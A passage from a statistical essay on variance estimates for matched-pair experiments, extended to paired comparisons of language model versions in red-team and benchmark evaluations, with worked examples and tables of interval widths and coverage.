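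Take two neighbouring pairs with differences $d_1$ and $d_2$. Their coin tosses are independent, so the squared gap $(d_1-d_2)^2$ averages $v_1+v_2+(\tau_1-\tau_2)^2$. If the two pairs have the same effect, the last term is zero and the squared gap reflects only the coin tosses. Adding up all the squared gaps and dividing by $B^2$ gives a variance estimate with the average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{near}}]=V+\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{r=1}^{B/2}(\tau_{2r-1}-\tau_{2r})^2$$

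The estimator that Bai and colleagues presented in 2025 looks different:

$$\hat V_{\text{near}}=\frac{1}{B}\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}d_i^2-\frac{2}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{B/2}d_{2r-1}d_{2r}\Big)$$

The two formulas are the same when the number of pairs is even, as multiplying out the squared gaps shows. The 2025 paper extends the method to groups of three or more units in which only one unit is treated or only one is a control. When there are several covariates, it recommends joining the groups with a matching algorithm.

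The excess now depends only on how much neighbouring pairs differ in their effects. It stays small even if the effect varies widely across the experiment, as long as the effect changes gradually along the covariate. If the covariate is unrelated to the effect, pairs are effectively matched at random, and the excess is on average the same as that of the pair-based estimate. An unlucky covariate can make the excess larger than the pair-based one, but always less than twice as large. In the four pairs of identical patients, joining pairs that have the same effect gives an estimate of 0, which is the true variance. Joining each unaffected pair with a pair that the drug helps gives 1/8, compared with 1/12 for the pair-based estimate.

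Bai and colleagues compare this estimator with Fogarty's in large experiments where both partners and neighbours become nearly identical on the covariates. The excess of the neighbour estimate is then never the larger of the two, and it is strictly smaller unless the average effect is a linear function of the covariates. In their simulations one covariate determines the pairing, and the regression includes that covariate only as a straight line. The table gives the average length of a nominal 95% interval, with its coverage in brackets:

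| How the effect depends on the covariate | Pairs | Pair-based estimate | Regression estimate | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 1.963 (100%) | 0.842 (98.5%) | 0.793 (97.6%) |
| Linear | 500 | 0.565 (100%) | 0.247 (99.5%) | 0.245 (99.5%) |
| Quadratic | 50 | 5.288 (100%) | 1.389 (100%) | 0.848 (98.0%) |
| Quadratic | 500 | 1.588 (100%) | 0.462 (100%) | 0.245 (99.5%) |

With a quadratic effect and 500 pairs, the neighbour estimate gives intervals about half as long as those from the regression. Adding the square of the covariate to the regression would have removed most of this difference, so the main advantage of the neighbour estimate is that it does not require knowing the shape of the effect.

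Coverage of 99.5% is still well above the nominal 95%. The simulated units differ in their effects even when they have the same covariate value, and neither method can remove the excess this causes. In this simulation, that excess makes the variance estimate twice the true variance.

A small excess does not show that a design is good. Bai and colleagues also simulated a perverse design that pairs the unit lowest on the covariate with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. When the effect is linear, every pair then has nearly the same average effect, and the pair-based estimate has almost no excess. With 500 pairs, all three intervals cover the true effect about 95% of the time, but they are about 1.52 long, six times as long as under good pairing.

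An analyst who treats two neighbouring pairs as one block of four and uses the standard formula for blocks can get intervals that miss the true effect too often. In the same perverse design, these intervals covered the true effect only 84% to 91% of the time.

De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar are less enthusiastic about comparing neighbours. They repeated their simulated 5% tests on the Moroccan microfinance data, this time with 26 of the 82 outcomes. With 20 pairs, the pair-based estimate gave 5.9% false positives and the neighbour estimate gave 13.1%. With 80 pairs, the figures were 5.2% and 8.3%. The neighbour estimate came close to 5% only with 320 pairs, which the researchers created by duplicating the data.

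The neighbour estimate is correct on average in these simulations, so the false positives come from its noise. It averages one squared term for every two pairs. With 20 pairs and normally distributed outcomes, this alone would raise the false-positive rate to about 8%. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar attribute the problem to a further property of their data. When chance produces a large effect estimate, the pair-based variance estimate tends to be large too, and the neighbour estimate follows it less closely. The paired experiments in their survey had a median of 28 pairs, and only one had more than 160.

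They also found no gain to offset this risk. In 152 published regressions, the neighbour estimate was on average 1.003 times the pair-based one. They could match pairs only on the earlier value of the outcome, since most of the data sets lacked the other covariates, and a covariate that better predicted the effect might have produced a gain. Still, the large improvements so far come from simulations designed to have strong effect heterogeneity. For an experiment with a few dozen pairs, the pair-based estimate remains the safer choice.

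### Bounds from the observed outcomes

In blocks with several treated and several control units, the excess comes from leaving out $S_\tau^2$, the variance of the individual effects. The data can sometimes show that this variance is not zero. If outcomes are more spread out with the treatment than without it, the treatment cannot have had the same effect on everyone. Since the correlation between the two potential outcomes is at most 1,

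$$S_\tau^2\ge(S_1-S_0)^2$$

An analyst can subtract this minimum instead of subtracting nothing. In 2014 Peter Aronow, Donald Green and Donald Lee went further and used the whole distribution of outcomes in each group. The variance of the effects is smallest when the units' outcomes rank in the same order under treatment as under control. Sorting both sets of outcomes, subtracting one from the other and taking the variance of the differences therefore gives the smallest variance compatible with the two distributions.

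For example, suppose that 75% of patients relapse without a drug and 25% relapse with it. The two standard deviations are equal, so the inequality above gives a minimum of zero. Sorting gives a minimum of 0.25. At least half of the patients must benefit for the relapse rate to fall by 50 percentage points, and the variance is smallest when exactly half do, with effects of −1 for one half and 0 for the other. In a trial that treats half of $N$ patients without pairing them, the usual variance estimate is about $0.75/N$. Subtracting $0.25/N$ lowers it by a third and shortens the interval by 18%.

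This approach does little for pairs. Each pair has only one treated unit and one control unit, so the analyst cannot measure the spread of outcomes within a pair or calculate a bound from it. Pooling the outcomes from all pairs does not solve the problem, as the two sets of four pairs show. In both experiments, half of the eight patients would relapse without the drug and none would relapse with it, so the variance of the individual effects is the same. But the pair-based estimate is already correct for the mixed pairs, so subtracting the pooled minimum there would understate the variance.

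Even in larger blocks, estimates based on the improved bounds may not be conservative, because the analyst must estimate the minimum from the same limited data. Bai and colleagues know of no estimator of this kind that is certain to be conservative without further assumptions.

### Which target the smaller estimates serve

The regression estimate and the neighbour estimate are conservative for the average effect on the units in the experiment. Fogarty shows that for a wider population, the regression estimate is still conservative if a new sample would have the same covariate values and only new outcomes, but it can be too small if the covariate values would also be new.

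When pairs are drawn at random from a population, the variation in effects between them is no longer excess, because it correctly accounts for chance in which pairs were drawn. The regression treats part of that variation as predictable and removes it.

In Fogarty's simulation with 100 groups, when every repetition draws new covariate values, the true variance for the population target is 0.437, and the variance estimate without covariates also averages 0.437. The estimate from the regression on the correct functions still averages 0.0460. A nominal 95% interval based on that estimate would contain the population effect only about 48% of the time. The regression on the ten raw covariates, although a worse model, would give an interval that contains it about 67% of the time.

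The neighbour estimate has the same limitation, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If the researcher draws individual units from the population and pairs them afterwards, the pair-based estimate exceeds the true variance by $h/(2B)$, as the previous section showed. Here $h$ is the variance of the average effect across covariate values. The neighbour estimate falls short by the same amount in large samples. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar show that an earlier estimator by Bai, Romano and Shaikh for this kind of sampling is the average of the two.

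### Adjusting the effect estimate itself

For a population target, there is little or no excess to remove, so an analyst who wants a shorter interval has to reduce the true variance by correcting the effect estimate for chance differences between treated and control partners. This also works for a fixed set of units.

In the earlier example of two classrooms with an effect of 10, the experiment yields an estimate of 6 or 14, depending on which classroom gets the television programme. Suppose the classrooms had scored 50 and 54 on an earlier test. If the first classroom gets the programme, the treated class started 4 points behind, and adding 4 to the observed 6 gives 10. If the second gets it, the treated class started 4 points ahead, and subtracting 4 from the observed 14 also gives 10. This correction reduces the variance of the estimate from 16 to 0.

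In general, let $\Delta w_i$ be the treated partner's covariate value minus the control partner's. The analyst regresses the differences $d_i$ on a constant and $\Delta w_i$, without centring, and takes the intercept as the effect estimate:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{adj}}=\bar d-\hat\beta\,\overline{\Delta w}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta w}$ is the average of the $\Delta w_i$. A regression of all the individual outcomes on the treatment, the covariate and a separate constant for each pair gives the same answer.

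The size of the gain depends on the slope. In pair $i$, $a_i$ is the gap between the partners after averaging each partner's two potential outcomes, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between them on the covariate. The coin toss makes the observed difference either $\tau_i+a_i$ or $\tau_i-a_i$, so its variance is $a_i^2$. If the analyst fixes the slope $\beta$ in advance, the adjustment changes the variance to $(a_i-\beta\delta_i)^2$. In the classrooms both gaps are −4, so a slope of 1 reduces the variance from 16 to 0. A slope of 3 would raise it to 64, because the two possible results would be 18 and 2.

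Adjusting with a poor slope can make the estimate less precise than no adjustment at all. In *Covariate Adjustment in Experiments with Matched Pairs*, Bai, Romano and colleagues (2023) find that this can happen when the regression omits pair constants. They study the population target when units are a random sample and the researcher pairs them on some covariates but not others. Without pair constants, the slope reflects how the covariate and the outcome are related across the whole sample, including differences between pairs that the design has already eliminated. With pair constants, the slope depends only on comparisons between partners. In large samples, the resulting estimate is never less precise than the plain average difference, and no other linear adjustment for the same covariates is more precise.

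Adjusting for a covariate helps only if the researcher did not use it for pairing. Partners are already nearly equal on the covariates used for pairing, so adjusting for these changes almost nothing in a large experiment. Researchers have good reasons to leave some covariates out of the pairing, since close matches become harder to find as the number of covariates grows, and some information may arrive only with the outcomes.

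In six of Bai and colleagues' simulated models, adjustment with pair constants cut the standard error by more than half. In one of these, with 200 pairs, the chance of detecting a real effect rose from 19% to 65%. In another model, the regression detected the effect 65% of the time with pair constants but 49% of the time without them, which was less often than the plain difference did (57%).

Real data again gave smaller gains. The same researchers reanalysed an experiment in Egypt that offered insurance against economic shocks to one owner in each of 1,412 pairs of small businesses. Adjustment with pair constants reduced the standard error for revenue by 10.2%, about as much as recruiting a quarter more pairs would have. For profits, they report that a two-step method reduced the standard error by 7.5%. The method first predicts the outcomes from a large set of covariates, using a regression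 that discards weak predictors, and then uses those predictions as the covariates in the regression with pair constants.

Adjustment alone does not reduce the excess for a fixed set of pairs. Since $\Delta w_i$ averages zero over the coin toss, the adjusted difference in each pair still averages $\tau_i$, and the variation in $\tau_i$ inflates the pair-based formula as much as before. Suppose the true variance is 4 and the excess is also 4, so the variance estimate averages 8. An adjustment that halves the true variance to 2 lowers the average estimate only to 6. The interval becomes 13% shorter, whereas an interval based on the true variance would become 29% shorter. Fogarty notes that the regression on pair averages also works with adjusted effect estimates, so a researcher whose target is the average effect on the units in the experiment can reduce both the true variance and the excess.

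## Whether the same excess arises when two versions answer the same prompts

Testers who compare two versions of a language model usually calculate the same pair-based interval for the result, even though they assign nothing at random. For language models, this practice goes back to Miller's guide. Wang (2025) uses the guide's approach in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* to measure the uncertainty in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models.

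### Miller's paired standard error

Miller splits a model's score on question $i$ into two parts:

$$s_i=x_i+\epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's average score on question $i$ over infinitely many runs, and $\epsilon_i$ is the random deviation from that average in a single run. In a red-team test, where a successful attack scores 1 and any other result scores 0, $x_i$ is the probability that prompt $i$ succeeds against the version being tested.

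An analyst who ignores the fact that both versions answered the same prompts adds up the two squared standard errors and takes the square root. Miller keeps this unpaired formula for cases where two developers report their results separately, perhaps on different random subsets of the questions. When the prompts are the same, the variance of the difference has another term:

$$\operatorname{var}(s_{\text{old}}-s_{\text{new}})=\operatorname{var}(s_{\text{old}})+\operatorname{var}(s_{\text{new}})-2\operatorname{cov}(x_{\text{old}},x_{\text{new}})$$

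The covariance involves only the $x$ parts because the two versions generate their responses separately, so their chance deviations are unrelated. The analyst doesn't have to calculate the covariance, because the pair-based estimate is computed from the differences and already includes it.

In the running example, both versions fail on 10% of attempts at the 100 direct requests. On the 100 role-play prompts, the old version fails on 60% of attempts and the new one on 20%. A score of 0 or 1 with mean $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the overall failure rates of 0.35 and 0.15 give variances of 0.2275 and 0.1275. The unpaired standard error is the square root of 0.355/200, or 0.0421. But both versions do worse on role-play, so their scores covary. The old version's failure probability is 0.25 above its mean on role-play prompts and 0.25 below it on direct requests, and the new version's is 0.05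 above and below its own mean. The covariance is therefore 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Subtracting twice the covariance from 0.355 leaves 0.33, which lowers the standard error to 0.0406.

The gain from pairing is small because single runs are so noisy that the two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.07. If the tester averages five runs per prompt, the correlation rises to 0.24, and pairing lowers the standard error from 0.0248 to 0.0222. Wang gives a more favourable example, in which the models solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing, a difference between two such models has to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

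### The excess does not depend on missing outcomes

Unlike a matched-pair experiment, a comparison of two versions has no missing outcomes, and the tester can repeat each measurement. As Wang points out, doctors cannot undo a treatment to get another independent result, and people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. A language model can receive the same prompt again with nothing carried over from the last conversation.

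The same excess arises when two versions answer the same prompts, even though no outcomes are missing. Its derivation assumed only that the differences $d_i$ are independent and that each has its own mean $\tau_i$ and variance $v_i$. In the experiment, $\tau_i$ is the average effect in pair $i$, and the coin toss produces $v_i$. In the comparison of versions, $\tau_i$ is the true difference in failure probability on prompt $i$, and the randomness of text generation produces $v_i$.

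If the target is the average difference on exactly the $n$ prompts in the test, Imai's result therefore applies unchanged, and the excess is the sample variance of the $\tau_i$ divided by $n$. Miller treats the prompts as random draws from an infinite population, and if the target is the average difference over that population, the variance estimate is correct on average. A single formula covers both targets, as well as finite populations of more than $n$ prompts.

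### Prompts from a finite pool

Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts at random, without replacement, from a developer's pool of $N$. The tester wants to estimate the average true difference over the pool. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the $\tau_i$ in the pool, with divisor $N-1$, and let $\bar v$ be the average of the $v_i$.

The draw makes the average $\tau_i$ of the chosen prompts vary, with variance $(1-n/N)\,S^2/n$. The factor $1-n/N$ is known in survey statistics as the finite-population correction. It is close to 1 when the pool is vast and 0 when the tester uses the whole pool, because then only one draw is possible. Text generation adds further variance. For a given set of prompts it contributes the sum of their $v_i$ divided by $n^2$, which averages $\bar v/n$ over all possible draws. The true variance of the average difference $\bar d$ is therefore

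$$V=\frac{\bar v}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\frac{S^2}{n}$$

To find what the pair-based estimate $\hat V$ averages, start with one particular draw. By the matched-pair derivation, $\hat V$ then averages the contribution from text generation plus the sample variance of the chosen $\tau_i$ divided by $n$. Over many draws, the sample variance of the chosen $\tau_i$ averages $S^2$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]=\frac{\bar v}{n}+\frac{S^2}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat V]-V=\frac{S^2}{N}$$

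The pair-based estimate leaves out the factor $1-n/N$, so the excess is the variance of the true differences divided by the pool size $N$. The excess is zero for an unlimited population, which is Miller's case. When the test set is the whole pool, $N$ equals $n$ and the excess is Imai's term. If the 200 prompts in the running example came from a pool of 400, half of them role-play, the true standard error would be 0.0394 and the pair-based estimate would be 0.0406.

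Recent work on evaluation uses the same correction in other settings. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies small random subsets of benchmarks, treats every score as a fixed number, so all the error comes from sampling and disappears when the subset is the whole benchmark. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) likewise derives a variance that goes to zero as $n$ approaches $N$. The ordinary standard error has no such factor and so corresponds to an infinite pool, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) remarks. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) addresses the practical consequence that intervals built for a population contain the true value too often when researchers check them against a fixed evaluation set.

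The correction can also make the standard error too small. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared the same model's results under different limits on the amount of text it could work through, using $n = 189$ of $N = 1{,}909$ search tasks. The study multiplied the entire standard error of the average paired difference by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, which is 0.95 here. That is correct if the scores already obtained are treated as fixed. If the target is performance over repeated runs, the factor should shrink only the part of the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. With all 1,909 tasks, the study's formula would give an interval of zero width, even though new runs would produce different scores.

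### Why one run per version is not enough

For the fixed-set target, only the within-prompt variance matters. With one run per version, the variance of the difference on prompt $i$ is

$$v_i=p_{\text{old},i}(1-p_{\text{old},i})+p_{\text{new},i}(1-p_{\text{new},i})$$

where the $p$'s are the two failure probabilities (Miller's $x_i$). One run does not provide enough information to estimate this. Suppose that the new version never fails, and that the old version always fails on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Half of the differences are then −1 and half are 0. Now suppose instead that the old version fails half the time on every prompt. About half of the differences will again be −1 and the rest 0. The pair-based estimate is about $0.25/n$ in both cases, but the true variance is 0 in the first and $0.25/n$ in the second.

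The researcher in the matched-pair experiment had the same problem with the two sets of patients, and could resolve it only with more information about them. The tester can resolve it by running the old version again. Every score will repeat if that version always fails on half of the prompts and never on the rest, but about half of the scores will change if it fails half the time on each prompt.

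Suppose each version answers every prompt $K$ times, with $K$ at least 2, and let $\hat p$ be the share of those runs in which it fails. An unbiased estimate of the variance of a single score is $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,K/(K-1)$. The average of $K$ scores has a variance $K$ times smaller, so the estimator for the fixed set is

$$\hat V_{\text{fix}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat p_{\text{old},i}(1-\hat p_{\text{old},i})+\hat p_{\text{new},i}(1-\hat p_{\text{new},i})}{K-1}$$

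With a single run, every $\hat p$ is 0 or 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the judge gives grades instead of 0 or 1, the tester replaces each fraction with the sample variance of the grades across runs, divided by $K$. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the same correction for a single model in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, and Miller and Wang give equivalent estimators.

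With two runs, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 1/4 if the runs disagree and 0 if they agree, so $\hat V_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of disagreements divided by $4n^2$. The running example has 400 combinations of a prompt and a version, and the two runs should disagree in about 116 of them. That gives 116/160,000, or 0.000725, and a standard error of 0.0269.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. In their study of code generation, they found that repetition was useful mainly for estimating the separate sources of variance, rather than for making the score more precise. An interval for the fixed set can't be calculated without those estimates. The runs must be independent. If a provider stores its answer to a prompt and returns it when the prompt is repeated, the runs agree artificially and $\hat V_{\text{fix}}$ is too small.

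*The Safety Operator* measures the spread of the overall difference across repetitions of the whole test. This also estimates the right quantity, but it discards the information in the individual prompts. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and a success probability of one half, and found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the prompt-by-prompt one. The ratio falls to about 33 if each prompt succeeds 10% of the time, which is more typical of attacks on a well-defended model. The whole-test estimate does have the advantage of remaining valid when something affects many prompts at once, such as a judge that is stricter in some repetitions than in others.

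A tester with a finite pool can combine the two variance estimates:

$$\hat V_{\text{pool}}=\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\hat V+\frac{n}{N}\,\hat V_{\text{fix}}$$

For 200 prompts from a bank of 1,000 known attacks, this gives the pair-based estimate a weight of 0.8 and the fixed-set estimate a weight of 0.2. The tester has to calculate $\hat V$ from one averaged difference per prompt. Treating all $nK$ runs as separate prompts would make the interval too narrow, because runs on the same prompt resemble one another.

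### More runs make the relative excess larger

The within-prompt variance $v_i$ in the running example is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 for a direct request and 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 for a role-play prompt, which averages 0.29. The true differences are 0 on half of the prompts and −0.40 on the rest, so their sample variance is 0.0402. With five runs, the 0.29 shrinks to 0.058 but the 0.0402 stays the same. The standard errors are:

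| Standard error | One run per version | Five runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.0421 | 0.0248 |
| Pair-based | 0.0406 | 0.0222 |
| True value for the fixed set | 0.0381 | 0.0170 |

The excess is 0.0402/200, or about 0.0002, in both columns. That is 14% of the true variance with one run and 69% with five, which makes the pair-based interval 7% and 30% too wide, respectively. As the tester adds runs, the true standard error for the fixed set approaches zero, but the pair-based standard error cannot fall below 0.0142.

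A tester who pays for repeated runs to detect small changes loses some of the benefit of the extra runs by using the pair-based interval. With five runs on these 200 prompts and variances like those above, the true difference must be about 5.8 percentage points for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 4.8 with the fixed-set interval.

In the most extreme case, no randomness remains. If the old version always fails on 20 of the 200 prompts, the new version never fails on those 20, and neither version ever fails on the other 180, then every repetition of the test gives a difference of −0.10. The fixed-set standard error is therefore 0, but the pair-based one is 0.0213, which gives an interval from −14.2 to −5.8 points. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the same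 case for a single model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others.

Testers can create this situation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with probabilities of success spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, the average rises to 3/4, and the variance between questions becomes about five times as large. If the variance of the differences between two versions increased in a similar way, the excess would grow.

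### Which target a red-team comparison needs

Miller and Wang both favour the population target. Wang argues that most people who run an evaluation care about an underlying ability rather than the particular questions, so the uncertainty has to include the choice of questions. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. B is certainly better on those questions. But each model's score would typically vary by about five between sets of 100 questions, so a new set could easily reverse the order. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, for basing their intervals on run-to-run variation alone.

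Ye disagrees when two models face the same problems. Someone who repeated such an evaluation would use the same problems again, so Ye concludes that the variation between problems is not sampling noise. Ye's other examples are reports on a published benchmark and audits of a fixed bank of test items. For broader questions, such as whether a training method limits what models can learn to solve, Ye accepts that the target is usually the population of problems.

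However, using the same prompts for both versions does not by itself determine whether the excess arises. Miller's paired formula also compares two models on the same questions, but it is meant for conclusions about the population of questions. Pairing removes variation in how difficult the prompts are for both versions, but not variation in the difference between the versions from prompt to prompt. Whether that remaining variation counts as error depends on whether the tester wants to draw conclusions about other prompts.

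A developer might keep a list of 200 attacks that worked on earlier versions and have since been fixed. Before each release, a tester checks whether any of them works again. The question is only about those 200 attacks, so the fixed-set target is right. Wang would presumably agree, since Wang allows fixed questions when the individual items matter, as with famous open problems or a driving test with published questions.

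The pair-based interval can hide a real regression in such a check. Suppose the new version always fails on three prompts that the old version always resisted, and nothing else has changed. The attack success rate rises by 1.5 points, with a pair-based standard error of 0.86 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 3.2 and includes zero. A tester who relied on this interval might approve a release that was certainly worse on three known attacks. Repeated runs would expose the problem, since the three failures would recur every time.

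A public claim that the new version is harder to misuse requires the pair-based interval, because people who want to misuse the model will write prompts that are not on any test list. With enough runs, the fixed-set interval would shrink almost to zero width, but the evidence about other attacks would still come from only 200 prompts. In the running example, a new list with more direct requests and less role-play would show a smaller improvement, and only the pair-based interval allows for that.

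Even so, the pair-based interval treats the prompts as a random draw, and they seldom are. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems from a programming website, and they call it an idealisation to treat those problems as a sample from a population. Attack prompts are probably even less representative, since researchers tend to collect the ones that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer. By the standard that applies to field experiments with volunteers, only the fixed-set interval is justified by how the data were produced.

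That is a good reason to limit the claim to the tested prompts, but most readers of a safety report will apply it to other prompts anyway. The pair-based interval is therefore the better choice for a claim about safety in use, if the tester says which prompts might be missing. Zhou and colleagues report intervals for both targets, which requires no extra testing once a test includes repeated runs.

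### Human testers and random assignment

The experimental problem returns in full when people attack the model in conversation. A human tester reacts to the model's answers, so two versions never receive the same sequence of messages. The tester also cannot start afresh with the other version, having already learned which tricks work. However, testers can restart an automated attacker without any memory of earlier attempts, so they can treat each attack goal as a prompt and each complete attack as one run.

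To compare two versions with human testers, a developer could match the testers in pairs by skill and toss a coin to decide which partner attacks which version. Each tester has two potential outcomes, one per version, and the developer sees only one of them. If the difference between the versions is larger for experienced testers than for beginners, the pair-based variance estimate is again too large for the testers in the study.

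Repeated sessions do not solve this problem as repeated runs do for prompts. Take an invented study with 40 pairs of testers, in which each tester holds ten independent sessions with the assigned version. In 20 pairs, the testers are experts who on average break the old version in 80% of sessions and the new one in 40%. In the other 20, they are beginners who break either version in 20% of sessions. Partners are not perfectly matched, and the stronger one always succeeds 10 points more often than the weaker one. Three standard errors are then of interest:

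| Calculation | Standard error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From variation between sessions only | 0.030 | 92% |
| True value for these testers | 0.034 | 95% |
| Pair-based | 0.047 | 99% |

The sessions show how much each tester's results vary, but not how the same tester would have done against the other version. An estimate based only on the sessions therefore leaves out the difference between partners and gives an interval that is too narrow. The pair-based estimate includes that difference but also adds the difference between pairs of experts and pairs of beginners. The developer knows which testers are experts, so a regression on each pair's average skill, as in Fogarty's method, could remove most of the excess.

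Published red-team studies have used parts of this design. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers attack Anthropic models of three sizes, each in a baseline version without safety treatment and three versions with different treatments. They assigned workers to models at random, without telling them which one they faced, and collected 38,961 attacks. They did not match workers in pairs, although skill varied widely and about 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks.

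Ganguli and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a regression in which each worker had their own level of success, and their main results held up. This accounts for the possibility that one model happened to face stronger attackers. But the regression assumes that the gap between two models is the same for every worker, so it leaves out the effect heterogeneity that causes the excess.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a study in which forty human testers attacked o1-preview, an OpenAI model, at five settings for how much computation it spent on reasoning. The testers wrote new attacks, which the researchers then reused. The order of the settings was random, and the testers did not know which one was in use. The researchers also rotated testers between batches to vary the tactics. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack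 at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest. Because the same people worked at several settings, differences in skill mattered less than they would have with a separate group for each, but testers could carry lessons from one setting to the next.

The researchers then tried the 20 successful prompts from each setting at the other four, which gave 80 prompts per setting. The share that succeeded fell from 36% at the lowest setting to 19% at the highest. This part of the study resembles an ordinary prompt comparison, which the researchers could repeat as often as they liked, but it is only partly paired. No setting was tested on the prompts that testers had found on it, so any two settings have only 60 prompts in common. If the two groups of 80 are treated as separate samples, the 17-point difference between the lowest and highest settings has a margin of error of about 14 points. The highest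 three settings, at 21%, 20% and 19%, are indistinguishable.

In a pilot programme called ARIA, NIST (2025) had people try to make applications break rules, for example by revealing how a television series ends. NIST defines a session as one tester working with one application, so each session yields an outcome for that application only. The pilot did not compare versions, and NIST warns that its example scores for three applications are not comparable because each had a different task. Comparing versions using such sessions would require assigning testers at random, and the analysis would have the same missing outcomes as in any other experiment.

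## How large the excess is in measured evaluations

The excess matters only if the true difference between two versions varies noticeably across prompts relative to the randomness of their answers. Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics and programming tests, which researchers have run many times.

### Noise in paired comparisons

Wang gathered millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, and compared every pair of models on the same questions. For each pair, Wang split the variance of the difference into prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the models' answers to a given question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the target is the average difference on exactly those questions, prediction noise is the true variance and data noise is the excess.

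Write $r$ for the data standard error divided by the prediction standard error of a single run. Averaging $K$ runs divides only the prediction variance by $K$, so the pair-based standard error exceeds the true one by the factor

$$\sqrt{1+Kr^2}$$

Wang's main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per model to each of its 500 mathematics problems, the data standard error is typically less than half the prediction standard error. For a typical pair of models and one run, the pair-based interval is therefore at most about 12% too wide for the fixed set of problems.

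The ratio was smaller still for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training). On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 software problems reported on GitHub, their data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error. That makes the interval only 1.4% too wide. The following table shows how quickly these figures grow with repeated runs:

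| Data standard error ÷ prediction standard error | Factor, 1 run | Factor, 5 runs | Factor, 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (SWE-bench Verified, related checkpoints) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| 1/2 (upper end for typical pairs on MATH500) | 1.12 | 1.50 | 3.16 |
| 1 (equal noise) | 1.41 | 2.45 | 6.08 |

Wang uses 36 runs as an example because, with a ratio of 1/6 for one run, that number makes the two kinds of noise equal. The total standard error then falls to 0.24 times the prediction standard error for one run. A tester interested only in those 500 problems could report 0.17 times that error, so the pair-based figure of 0.24 is 41% too large for that tester.

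A smaller trial gave results consistent with this arithmetic. Wang first compared the two training runs using one answer per question and found a difference 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased this to 3.5 standard errors. If the checkpoints behave like five independent runs, a ratio of 1/6 would give 3.6.

The excess for HumanEval is in the same range. Its paired standard error falls from about 4 percentage points for one run to 1 or 2 points after averaging over many runs. If what remains is all data noise, the pair-based interval for one run is between 3% and 15% too wide.

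These small figures depend on the temperature. Prediction noise tends to be larger than data noise at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, which Wang considers more natural. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but data noise was larger at 0.2. When data noise is larger, even a single run gives an interval more than 41% too wide for the fixed set.

The total noise hardly changed between the two temperatures, so a tester cannot judge the excess from the total. Wang's simple model predicts the total well. It assumes that two systems have the same probability $u$ of solving each question, and that $u$ varies between questions according to a U-shaped Beta distribution with mean $p$. The variance of the difference on one question is $2u(1-u)$, which averages exactly $p(1-p)$ under the Beta distribution Wang chose. The standard error of the difference is then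 $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the same as for one system's score. The excess is zero in this model because both systems have the same $u$ on every question, but the formula still predicted the total at low temperature, when data noise was the larger part.

Measuring the excess requires repeated runs and a correction for prediction noise. Averages of five runs still contain some of this noise, which inflates the estimated variation between questions if left uncorrected. In Wang's tests on MATH500, uncorrected estimates of the data variance were off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions. Subtracting the fixed-set estimate $\hat V_{\text{fix}}$ from the pair-based estimate $\hat V$ makes this correction and gives an unbiased estimate of the excess.

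### Single scores and differences

A study by Zhou and colleagues seems to contradict Wang. They tested 16 models from five providers on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompt templates, which gave 15,840 scored runs. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs, pass or fail, on about 80% of the problems, which leaves little prediction noise.

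A common way of analysing repeated runs treats the 495 runs of one model under one template as 495 independent observations. For the median model, the resulting interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, this interval contained the population value only 60% to 72% of the time, but the fixed-set value at least 99.6% of the time.

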